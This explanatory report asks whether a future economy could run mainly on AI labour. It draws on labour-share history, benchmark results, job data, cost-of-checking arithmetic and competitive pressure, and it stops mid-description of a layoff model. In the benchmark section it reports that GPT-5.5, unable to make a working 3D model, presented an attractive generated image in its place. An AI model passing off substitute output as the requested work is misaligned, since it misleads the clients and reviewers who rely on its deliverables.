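# Would a future economy run mainly on AI labour, and what would push it there?

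## What would it mean for AI labour to drive an economy?

An economy runs on AI labour to the extent that AI systems, and the machines they control, do work that would otherwise need a person. Economists have argued for two centuries over whether machines could displace human work as a whole, rather than only in particular trades. The argument has revived now that AI companies are trying to build systems that could do any job. It concerns both how far the shift could go and whether ordinary commercial pressure, such as the need to cut costs and keep up with faster rivals, would drive it even if no person or AI set out to bring it about.

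"Driven mainly by AI" can mean several things, which we can distinguish by looking at a single company. Suppose it makes kitchen chairs. Workers cut the wood and answer the emails. A manager decides what to make and what to charge. An investor paid for the workshop and collects the profit. Households buy the chairs.

If a chair company replaces its workers with robots that cut the wood and software that answers emails, AI does most of the company's *tasks*, but the manager and the customers are still people. If an AI system then replaces the manager and chooses the designs, sets the prices and picks the suppliers, AI also makes the company's *business decisions*.

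Software could choose where to put the investor's money, as it could make other business decisions, but she would still receive the income from her shares. The money the company used to spend on wages now goes partly to her as higher profit, partly to the firms that own the AI system and its computers, and partly to customers if competition has forced down the price of chairs. So AI labour can earn a very large share of income while people receive all of it. An AI system would receive income itself only if the law let it hold the shares in its own name.

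Software that orders a chair for a family doesn't replace the family as the customer, because the family still wants the chair. *Final demand* is spending on things wanted for their own sake, not as inputs for making other things. It would pass to AI only if AI systems used up resources for purposes that serve no human consumer. Scott Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy?* takes this idea to its limit by imagining companies that trade only among themselves.

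### Why the four can move separately

AI's share of tasks and its share of income are the measures that diverge most easily. If AI does nine-tenths of the work on a chair for pennies and the last tenth still needs a carpenter, most of the chair's cost may be the carpenter's pay. Something similar has happened to computing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Philip Trammell of the research institute Epoch, cited the economist Chad Jones's finding that the number of transistors in the world has grown a trillionfold or more while computing's share of the economy has fallen. The share fell because prices dropped so fast. Patel also gave a reason to doubt that this will continue. An H100, an Nvidia chip for running AI, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, although better chips have come out since.

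Decision-making can also shift to machines separately from other work. A delivery company whose software tells every driver where to go next has automated many decisions but none of the driving, while a warehouse can automate its physical work and leave the decisions to human managers. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists income distribution and decision-making power as separate problems among its nine "Grand Challenges".

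The clearest treatment of final demand comes from tax economics. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* describes two stages. In Stage 1, labour's role shrinks but people remain the main consumers. In Stage 2, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and also absorb a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. Taxes on wages fail in Stage 1 because the most they can raise, as a share of output, falls to zero as the owners of capital come to receive all income. Taxes on consumption still work because people are still buying things. In Stage 2, even consumption taxes may be inadequate, and the government has to tax the AI systems' capital directly. An economy could stay in Stage 1 indefinitely, because people can remain the main consumers even if wages disappear.

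### Tasks, shares and substitutes

A *task* is one piece of work within a job. In Imas's example, a doctor fills in insurance documents and calls pharmaceutical companies as well as seeing patients. *Automation* means that a machine takes over a task from a person, and it can gradually reduce the number of people a job needs. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, wrote that handling a million long-distance calls had taken several thousand telephone operators thirty years earlier, several hundred a decade after that, and only a few dozen by the time he was writing.

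*Compute* is the computing capacity available to run AI systems, mostly chips in data centres. The amount of work AI can do depends on compute roughly as the amount of work a human workforce can do depends on headcount. For example, a company that wants to double the work it gets from an AI bookkeeper rents about twice the computing time.

The *labour share* is the fraction of national income paid to people for their work. The rest is the *capital share*, which goes to the owners of assets such as buildings, land, machines and companies. If the chair company adds $100,000 to national income in a year and pays $60,000 of it in wages, its labour share is 60%.

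Whether more machines raise or lower that figure depends on whether machines and workers are *substitutes* or *complements*. Trammell explains complements in *Capital in the 22nd Century* with the example of hammers and hands. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, and hands become more valuable when hammers are plentiful. In an invented example, an economy has 1,000 machines that each earn their owners $40, and it pays $60,000 in wages. Its total income is $100,000, and its capital share is 40%. The number of machines then doubles while the number of workers stays the same, and each added machine is worth a little less than the one before.

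- If earnings per machine slide to $20, the owners still get $40,000, but total income has risen to about $130,000. The capital share has fallen to 31%, so machines and workers are complements.
- If earnings slide only to $35, the owners get $70,000 out of about $137,500. The capital share has risen to 51%, so they are substitutes.

Wages go up in both cases, to about $90,000 and $67,500. A falling labour share doesn't by itself mean falling pay.

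Definitions of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) vary. OpenAI, as quoted by Korinek and Lockwood, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The stricter definition is AI that can do every kind of paid work a person can do, including a plumber's and a chief executive's. AI could meet OpenAI's definition while carpentry, for example, still needed people. The difference matters because as long as some necessary work needs people, those who do it can still earn a large share of all income. *Full automation* means that every task needed for production can be done without people, even if people still do some of them.

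### Why statisticians count AI's earnings as capital income

Statistical offices compile national income under a common rulebook, the System of National Accounts. In these accounts, employees receive pay, and an asset's earnings go to its owner. AI counts as an asset. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the rulebook, classifies AI systems as a special type of software, while a robot containing AI remains equipment.

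When the chair company replaces a bookkeeper on $40,000 a year with AI, it no longer pays that sum as labour income. If it buys a software licence that runs for more than a year, the licence counts as the company's asset and the saving adds to its profit. If it pays for AI month by month, the payment counts as a purchased input, like electricity, and the income goes to the supplier, which pays some of it to its engineers and keeps the rest as a return on its software and data centres. In both cases, any of the $40,000 that does not go to other workers' wages or lower chair prices has moved from labour to capital. This is why economists treat a fall in labour's share of income as the usual sign that machines are taking over work.

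Labour's share of income is an imperfect sign of automation, partly because engineers are still paid to build the machines. Trammell told Patel that in a sense "nothing has yet been completely automated", because even a machine that does the last step alone was made with a lot of human work. Counting the whole supply chain, he put the capital share of American computers and electronics at a stable 50% or so. The figures also depend on accounting methods, and Imas mentioned a dispute over whether the labour share has really fallen in the past few decades or whether accounting changes produced the drop. AI is also hard to identify in the data. Coyle and Poquiz note in *Making AI Count* that the new statistical rulebook makes AI a distinct asset, but that AI investments, inputs and outputs remain difficult to value. The draft only encourages countries to report AI separately from other software.

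### The share that stayed near 60%

According to the figure Patel uses, about 60% of income has gone to wages for a very long time. Trammell says the capital share in developed countries has moved between 20 and 40%. Imas calls this stability a "Kaldor fact", after the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who listed the long-run regularities that a theory of growth should explain.

Steam, electricity and computers all arrived during that time, and the stock of machines per worker grew enormously. If machines displaced labour as a whole, the labour share should have fallen. It didn't, so many economists doubted that displacement in one trade after another would ever add up to displacement everywhere. The standard explanation is that labour and capital are complements. Trammell compares them to left and right shoes. People's spending on the two stays in proportion because neither is useful without the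 other.

The French economist Thomas Piketty disagreed, arguing in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that capital had long been a good substitute for labour. He pointed to Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when the capital stock (relative to output) and the capital share were both low. Trammell replies that heavy regulation of capital in those decades could explain this, and that evidence from elsewhere contradicts Piketty's view. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies also found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States.

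Those estimates seem like strong evidence about the past, but they all describe machines that needed people to build, run or repair them. A machine that could do every task would be a different kind of case. Robots could then make more robots without a shortage of workers reducing the value of each one, and Trammell expects the share of income that goes to their owners to rise towards 100%. By the same reasoning, if AI fell a little short of full automation, labour would still be a bottleneck for some important goods, so demand for it would soar and the labour share could even rise. Even with full automation, some paid work might remain, since people may go on paying for things partly because a person provides them.

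### From Ricardo to the economics of AGI

In 1821, David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to retract his earlier opinion that labour-saving machines benefited every class. He now thought they were often "very injurious" to workers, and he gave a worked example.

In an example of Ricardo's, a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. Each year his men produce goods worth £15,000, and he lives on the £2,000 of profit. One year he has half the men build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 from the goods, which leaves £5,500 for next year's wages. His capital is still £20,000 and his profit still £2,000. The fund that pays his workers has shrunk by more than half, even though nobody in the example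 wanted to get rid of them. Ricardo concluded that an owner has sufficient motive to install a machine whenever it raises net income, even if total output falls.

Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), argued that machinery could lower wages in only two cases. In the first, which came from Ricardo, building the machine takes workers away from making the goods that workers live on. In the second, the machine consumes more of those goods than it produces. Ricardo had also described a similar case, in which a farmer gives the food of fifty men to horses. A modern version would be a data centre that outbid households for land and electricity and gave them less in return.

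Imas told Patel that Ricardo was right that machines would take the old jobs but wrong about employment. Apart from 2000, he said, the employment rate among people of prime working age has never been higher than in 2026. Machine-made goods became cheap, and people spent the savings on services. This is a little unfair to Ricardo, who wrote that inventions come gradually and that owners would save part of their gains and hire again. But his argument relied on the premise that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men", which would no longer hold under full automation.

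Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, warned that workers could lose their place as horses did when tractors came. In a 1983 chapter that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted, he argued that the first industrial revolution raised the demand for labour because engines replaced muscle but needed people to guide them, whereas computers replace the guiding too. A 1982 passage, which Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes, makes the same point, that labour had always been the "principal factor of production" and might not remain so. Leontief argued that wage cuts would only delay this, as smaller rations of oats would have delayed the switch to tractors, because machines keep improving and wages can fall only so far.

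He also pointed out that rising output per worker does not prove that employers still need workers. If you divide the harvest by the number of horses, horses look more and more productive until they disappear. Similarly, output per telephone operator grows without limit as the number of operators approaches zero.

More than forty years later, the unemployment Leontief feared has not arrived. His mechanism may still be sound, since the computers of 1983 could control very little, but he gave no way to tell when it would start to displace workers. He also saw limits to his comparison between workers and horses, because people "can reason" and, in a democracy, can vote. Imas adds that buyers may care who does the work, as when a patient wants a human doctor, whereas farmers did not care whether a horse did the ploughing.

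Economists have since turned to the case that Ricardo ruled out. In September 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, published *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a collection of sixteen studies edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026). The editors asked contributors to assume that AI at least as capable as the best human minds exists. The studies therefore describe what would follow from such AI and are not evidence that it is coming.

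The contributors share that assumption but stress different things. As Agrawal and colleagues summarise in their introduction, Pascual Restrepo finds that labour's share of income approaches zero even though people keep some economic role, with wages settling near the cost of the compute that could replace them. Ben Jones finds that experiments, regulators and slow adoption would hold back innovation however intelligent the AI is. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh study AI agents that act in markets on their own account, while Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig ask whether AI would centralise decisions now dispersed among firms.

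## How much of today's work do AI systems do?

The NBER collection assumes an AI that doesn't exist yet. The systems on sale in late 2026 do some tasks to a professional standard and fail at others that look no harder. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of an economy's work that they do, partly because the data are poor. Imas told Patel that economists aren't really tracking which jobs appear and disappear. He also said that O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, is out of date and of very low quality. The available evidence consists of tests of what AI can do alone, some usage figures (often from the companies that sell it), and job and pay statistics in which its effect may or may not show up.

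### Tests on professional work

The test closest to real commerce is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built with the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes the design. The researchers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and kept 240. Each comes with the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and was worth $200. An AI agent, a model that can operate a computer by itself, gets the same brief and files. Three reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's, and the agent's work passes if at least two of them think a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

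When the test came out, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of the same company's Opus 4.8 (8.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (6.3%). Better models explain only part of the rise, because the testers also improved the conditions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a second agent now criticises each draft as a demanding client would, and the worker agent revises it. The spending limit per project has also risen from $30 at launch to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. Spending matters for any claim that AI is already cheaper than a freelancer, because at a pass rate of 15.8%, an agent that costs $32 per attempt costs about $200 for each project a client would accept.

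Many of the failures look good at first sight. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts but had crude prongs. GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Its 3D model was malformed, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. To catch this, a reviewer has to open the 3D file in the right software, which AI systems still do badly. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human reviewers passed, so scores based on AI grading deserve some suspicion.

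The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. They exclude physical work and work that requires dealing directly with clients, such as tutoring or customer service, so even a score of 100% wouldn't mean AI could do all remote work. The exclusions could also leave out some work that AI does well, since answering customers' routine questions may be easier for it than designing a ring.

OpenAI's test GDPval gives a far higher figure for office work. As Epoch AI describes it, the test has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy, and the tasks involve producing documents, spreadsheets, presentations and similar work. An expert in the field ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the AI and one by a human professional. In the results published with OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7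 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. All three figures are OpenAI's own, including those for its rivals' models.

GPT-5.5 scores about 85% on GDPval and 6% on the freelance test, though both count a tie with the professional as success. Some of the gap may come from the judging, since GDPval's experts don't know which work is the human's and the freelance test's reviewers do. Most of it probably comes from the work itself. In one GDPval task, a technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The brief already lists all five musicians, the microphones and monitors each one needs, and the direction in which to number the monitors. In a real job, finding all that out might be half the work. Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar criticism of both tests in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They think that progress on the tests will go along with real usefulness,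 but that a high score wouldn't show that AI could do a whole digital job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.5 on the GDPval tasks, but the ranking that includes them compares models only with one another, so it doesn't measure how often they would beat a person. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points. Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1,857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,856) were within the margin of error. The points are Elo ratings, as in chess, with a DeepSeek model set at 1,600. By the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5's 266-point lead means it should beat the DeepSeek model in about 82% of comparisons.

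Agents do much worse when they have to find things out for themselves. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested them in eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored 12%. Agents had up to eight hours per task, and in the finance tasks they had to find what they needed among thousands of files, according to the Turkish technology site Tamindir (*En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*). Only one model scored above zero in finance, and none did in law. The scores probably understate what agents can do. Safety filters held back both Opus 5.5, the top model, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in some fields. The tasks also came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, and these start-ups have some interest in showing that there is plenty left to learn.

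Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 long professional tasks with outcomes that graders can verify. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of them, with an average score of 77.4%. The average presumably includes credit for partly finished work, which an employer would still need somebody to complete.

These scores can't be averaged into a share of all work, because each depends on who chose the tasks, but they can help show how AI's share might grow. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, gathered over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. They found AI improving gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. Gradual improvement can still produce a jump in a score based on a pass mark, which could explain why a freelance score doubled from one Anthropic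 model to the next. If many of an agent's designs are just short of what a client would accept, a small gain in quality makes many of them acceptable at once. Scale Labs saw the earlier part of this pattern, when newer agents steadily beat older ones in direct comparisons but almost none of their projects passed.

### From use to output

How much work AI does depends on how people use it, not only on what it can do. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But the number of users doesn't measure how much work AI does, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is counted much like a firm that has handed over its bookkeeping.

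In a release of 2 December 2026 carried by Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that weekly requests to its most advanced models per active business user rose 3.5 times between April and November, with technical departments in the lead. The figure is self-reported, and requests are an imprecise measure of work, because an agent may have done a day's work through many requests, or an employee may have asked five times to get one usable answer.

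Even useful AI answers don't necessarily increase output. Suppose AI lets a chair company's designer draw ten chairs a week instead of two. If the workshop can still build only one new model a month, the company sells no more chairs than before. Counting drawings would show a fivefold gain that doesn't appear in the company's accounts. There is still no established method for measuring AI's productivity gains, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*.

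Some of the benefit also never enters national income. Stanford HAI gives an estimate of $172 billion a year for the "consumer surplus" Americans get from generative AI, the difference between what it is worth to users and what they pay for it. Someone who gets free help with a letter is better off, but nobody earns income from it. If they would otherwise have paid a person to help, measured income falls.

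Spending on AI is much easier to see in the growth figures than AI labour is, and it's easy to mistake one for the other. Corporate investment in AI more than doubled worldwide in 2025. GDP includes spending on a data centre during construction, before any AI inside it has done any work. If a company spent $1 billion on an American data centre, including $600 million on imported chips, statisticians would subtract the imports and GDP would rise by $400 million. Much of that would be pay for electricians, builders and engineers, so the AI boom would have raised demand for human work that year.

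If the company then spends the same $1 billion every year, GDP stays higher but this spending no longer makes it grow. Growth from AI labour would come from the data centre's customers getting more output from the same staff, or the same output from fewer, and it could continue after construction had levelled off. Stanford HAI reports that revenue at the leading AI companies grew at historically fast rates in 2025, and the rising rent on old H100 chips would be unlikely if the new data centres stood idle. This is evidence that people are paying to use AI, but it doesn't show how much human work AI has replaced.

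### Jobs

Freelance markets are a good place to look for early effects of AI, because a client can stop hiring without laying anybody off. In a working paper, Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that demand fell by about 7% in the categories where language models can do the most.

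Clients also began to choose freelancers differently after ChatGPT came out. Siddiq and Zhang measured how well a freelancer's profile, education, job history and ratings together predicted who would get the work. In the categories exposed to AI, this predictive power fell by about 7.8%, while the hourly rate became a better predictor and demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. One explanation is that a mediocre writer with a chatbot is now a closer match for a good one, so clients have less reason to pay more for the good one. The timing fits AI, although anything else that affected those categories after November 2022 would look much the same.

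Demand for freelancers fell even though agents were failing nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index. AI can reduce the need for a freelancer without finishing the whole project. For example, a client who drafts a text with a chatbot may hire an editor for two hours instead of a writer for ten.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, is more positive, finding that AI-related projects on the platform have larger budgets and involve more hours of work. Both companies have an interest in emphasising this result. It is compatible with the fall that Siddiq and Zhang found, since routine contracts could dwindle while a smaller number of projects that use AI grew larger.

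The evidence on employees is more disputed, and most of the argument is about programmers. The Decoder summarises a Federal Reserve Board study that found that growth in American programming jobs had nearly halved since ChatGPT's launch, leaving roughly 500,000 fewer jobs than expected over three years. The researchers warn against reading that number as a count of lost positions. If a hypothetical trade with a million jobs had been adding 60,000 a year, but added only 30,000 a year for the next three years, it would end up 90,000 jobs short of the forecast. It would still have grown, and perhaps nobody in it would have lost a job. The shortfall also depends on the starting trend. If the earlier growth was an unsustainable hiring boom, most of the "missing" jobs would never have existed, even without AI.

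There is another reason for caution. Researchers at several American universities found in an earlier study that the downturn for programmers and writers began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, so something else must have started it. One candidate is the rise in interest rates that the Federal Reserve began that March, which made it more expensive for technology companies to expand. AI could still have deepened or prolonged the slump.

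Employers now name AI as a reason for layoffs. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies directly attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. Even if every attribution is right, that is less than one in a thousand American jobs. The count misses firms that cut jobs because of AI without giving that reason, and firms that stop hiring. It may also include cuts that AI didn't cause, because a company with weak sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating.

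Across the whole labour market, the Yale Budget Lab has found no changes due to AI so far, and The Decoder knows of no study that shows a significant overall effect. This fits with the near-record employment rate that Imas mentioned. It's fairly strong evidence against mass displacement up to now, but much weaker evidence that AI has harmed no one's prospects, since an employment rate still counts people who move to worse-paid jobs as employed. Imas gave Patel the example of American telephone operators, whose work was automated over about twenty years from 1920, although the technology already existed. Most of them found other jobs at lower pay.

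### Income, and who built the machines

Economists still dispute whether labour's share of income has fallen over the past few decades, so that share isn't a conclusive measure of how much work AI systems do today. One paper that Imas cited to Patel finds no decline when the accounting method is kept the same throughout.

Labour's measured share of national income depends partly on how statisticians count software. American statisticians used to treat a company's purchase of software as a running cost, but since 1999 they have treated it as an investment. Take a company with $100,000 left after it has paid for wood and electricity, which spends $60,000 on wages and $10,000 on software. If the software counts as a running cost, the company adds $90,000 to national income and labour's share is 67%. If it counts as an investment, the company adds the full $100,000 and labour's share is 60%,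 although wages are the same. As companies buy more software, the gap between the two methods widens, and labour's share appears to fall. Neither method is simply wrong, since software does last for years, as machines do. Whichever is better, language models can't have caused a decline that began decades ago.

Even a correct national figure could fail to show that full automation had started, since people might spend most of their money on the few things that robots didn't make. Trammell instead suggests taking one product at a time and tracing its cost back through the whole supply chain, a method similar to Leontief's input-output analysis.

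In an invented example, a factory uses robots to make more robots. Each one sells for $100,000, of which $30,000 goes to wages, $20,000 goes to the owners, and $50,000 replaces the robots that wore out in making it. The factory's own wages are 30% of the price. But the worn-out robots came from the same kind of factory, so 30% of their price also went to wages, which adds $15,000. The robots that wore out in making those add another $7,500, and so on. Wages add up to $60,000 in total, so labour's share through the whole chain is 60% and capital's is 40%.

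If the factory needed no paid workers, there would be no wages at any link in the chain. Capital's share through the chain would be 100%, and robots could multiply without any more people. The measure can therefore test whether capital is becoming "truly self-replicating", a question Trammell discussed in an interview with Forethought, a research organisation. He finds a share of only roughly 50% for American computers and electronics, but he expects it to reach 100% for at least some goods, and told Patel that this would be a "qualitative shift".

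This measure could rise without machines replacing anyone, because capital's share includes profit from high prices. If a chip company with few rivals doubled its prices, capital's share through the chain would go up, although the factories would need as many people as before. The last few per cent of labour's share could also be the hardest to remove. A chain that is 95% capital can't grow freely if the remaining 5% pays for a few hundred engineers whom nobody knows how to replace.

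## Why would competing firms replace people with AI?

A firm can save money with an AI system that often fails, as long as it can detect the failures cheaply. For example, a worker paid $40 an hour costs $80 for a two-hour task. If an AI attempt costs $6 and a person on the same wage spends 18 minutes checking it, which costs $12, each attempt costs $18 in total. If the checker catches every failure and the AI retries until it succeeds, the expected cost is $18 divided by the success rate, or $30 at a 60% success rate. The AI is cheaper than the worker if its success rate is above 22.5%.

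This formula assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. Often it isn't. For example, a system that can't read a technical drawing will keep failing. A more cautious firm would allow one try and give the failed tasks to the worker. The expected cost is then $18 plus the failure rate times $80, or $50 at 60% success. The firm saves less, but the break-even point is still 22.5%.

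| | Cost at 60% success, with retries | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|
| $6 attempt, $12 check | $30 | 22.5% |
| Attempt falls to $1 | $22 | 16% |
| Check falls to $4 | $17 | 12.5% |
| Both fall | $8 | 6% |

Even free AI would have to succeed at least 15% of the time to break even, because somebody still has to check its work. Higher reliability doesn't change the break-even success rate, but it means more tasks reach that rate. It also lowers the cost of tasks already above it. For example, if success rises from 60% to 90%, the cost of a task falls from $30 to $20.

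The AI's reliability matters much more if the checker sometimes misses a failure. Suppose the checker misses one failure in ten and each missed failure costs the firm $1,000. If the AI succeeds 60% of the time, about 6% of the accepted work is bad and the expected cost rises from $30 to $91, so the firm should keep the worker (assuming the worker makes no such mistakes). If the AI succeeds 95% of the time, the expected cost is only $24.

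Current systems fall on both sides of the break-even point. Stanford HAI reports that agents fail roughly one in three attempts on structured benchmarks, which would put the cost at $27 in this example. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, 15.8%, is below the break-even point. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

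The cost of using an AI agent for a task varies widely. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents on data tasks and found that a basic run cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and about five cents with a GLM model, at list prices from October 2026. Having several agents share the work multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the type of model. Costs also vary between runs of the same agent, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found in experiments on coding tasks that the more expensive runs weren't more successful. A firm may therefore know its average cost but be unable to predict the cost of any one job.

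Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that when leading models succeed at a task half the time, they cost roughly 3% of what a person would. For a task that costs $80 when a person does it, that would be $2.40 per attempt. If checking each attempt costs $12, the firm would spend an average of $28.80 per successful result, including $24 on checking. For work like this, a cheaper way to check would save the firm far more than a cheaper model.

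The firm also still needs people to check the work. At a 60% success rate, the checker spends 30 minutes on each finished task, down from the two hours a worker used to take. One person can then do the work of four, so the firm can replace three workers without automating the whole job.

### Copies, speed and idle time

A firm pays more than wages for human work, because it also has to find and train each person. Suppose hiring and training a bookkeeper costs $10,000, while connecting an AI system to the firm's records, writing its instructions and testing it costs $100,000. The AI system is a poor choice for filling one position, but the firm can run 200 copies of it, which brings the setup cost down to $500 per position. The copies also share faults, so a misunderstanding about sales tax that would affect one bookkeeper's accounts can affect all 200 sets.

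An AI system can work all 168 hours of the week, over four times a standard working week. A firm can rent more AI for a busy month, then stop without paying severance, and can finish a large job sooner by dividing it among copies. A writer for Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, described a main GPT-6 Astra agent that managed 20 to 50 others in parallel. The writer, an enthusiast, estimated that such work costs $100 over two days, compared with $200 to $1,000 a day for a person. The example shows why a firm might consider more than the price of one attempt.

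Copying an AI is only cheap if there are enough chips to run the copies. Epoch AI wrote in October 2026 that the computing capacity under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. This suggests that a shortage of chips wouldn't confine AI labour to a few firms, though the capacity may not be enough to replace the workforce, because an agent may do much less than a worker.

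### How fast is AI work getting cheaper?

Estimates of the fall in the price of AI differ partly because some measure the price per token and others measure the cost of a task. Suppliers charge by the *token*, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses, including those it uses to reason before it answers. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more.

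In an early comparison of per-token prices, Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. For other levels of performance, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of running whole benchmarks instead, and found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold per year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of completing tasks to a given standard, using whichever model and amount of reasoning was cheapest, fell 13-fold per year.

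*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. After adjusting for capability, the list price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The price of a typical existing model hardly changed. The decline came from new models that were better but cost about the same, and it stopped in the first seven months of 2026. The estimate also depends on which benchmarks measure capability. When Zhu left out six that AI companies may have trained on, the decline slowed to about 29% a year.

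The estimates differ partly because they use different prices. Zhu averages over all the models on sale, while the estimates of faster decline track the cheapest model that is good enough, a price buyers get only by switching whenever a cheaper model appears. But this can't be the whole explanation, because prices for the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data also fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on how capable they had to be, whereas a 13-fold fall would be 92%. The estimates also cover different periods and use different standards of performance.

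Zhu's data don't show that the price per completed task has fallen. They don't refute the 13-fold estimate either, because the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate. An earlier version of the study reported a per-task result, but Zhu has withdrawn it.

Cheaper hardware can explain only part of a 13-fold fall in price. Epoch AI finds that each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, which would cut the cost of a fixed amount of computing by about a third a year. The rest would have to come from more efficient models and software, or from suppliers accepting lower margins.

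The dispute makes only a small difference for the $80 task, because the firm still pays $12 for each check. If the price of an attempt fell by 40% in a year, from $6 to $3.60, the cost at 60% success would fall from $30 to $26. If the price fell 13-fold, to 46 cents, the cost would be about $21. The price of AI would matter much more for work that software can check almost for free, such as code that has to pass a set of tests. There the cost at 60% success would be $6 after the 40% fall and 77 cents after the 13-fold fall.

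### From an option to a pressure

Competition can push a firm to use AI once a rival does. Suppose ten firms each charge $90 for a task, pay a worker $80 and keep $10. One firm switches to AI at a cost of $30 and cuts its price to $70. It now makes $40 on each sale, while a rival that matches its price and still pays a worker loses $10. The rivals can adopt AI, cut wages or look for customers who will pay extra for human work. If they all adopt AI and compete for customers, the price drifts down towards $30. Most of the saving then goes to customers, and a firm that went back to paying a worker $80 would lose money at that price.

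Investors can push a company to replace staff with AI before it loses any customers. If shareholders believe that a company spending $80 on its work could do it with AI for $30, they can demand a new manager or sell to a buyer who plans to make the switch. New firms add to the pressure because they have nobody to lay off and no old procedures to replace. Even if the managers of every existing firm agreed to keep their staff, a new firm could open with almost no employees.

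Some large companies have already cut jobs in moves that they attribute to AI. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. Whatever the real reasons for these cuts, Dorsey's prediction could lead shareholders of other companies to ask why those companies haven't done the same.

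The pressure is weaker where rivals are few or regulation keeps new firms out. A monopoly would save the same $50 per task as any other firm, but it could survive without the saving. The pressure extends beyond routine work, since a firm can make the same comparison for its managers.

### The AI Layoff Trap

Workers are also customers, so layoffs can reduce spending on firms' products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms would still replace workers with AI, even if every firm could foresee the fall in spending.

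In the model, identical firms sell the same product, and each decides once, at the same time as the others, what fraction of its tasks to give to AI. Each additional task is harder to integrate than the last. Wages are fixed. Workers spend a set share of their income on the product, and those who lose their jobs replace part of their lost income through new work or benefits. The firms' owners spend none of their profits on the product.

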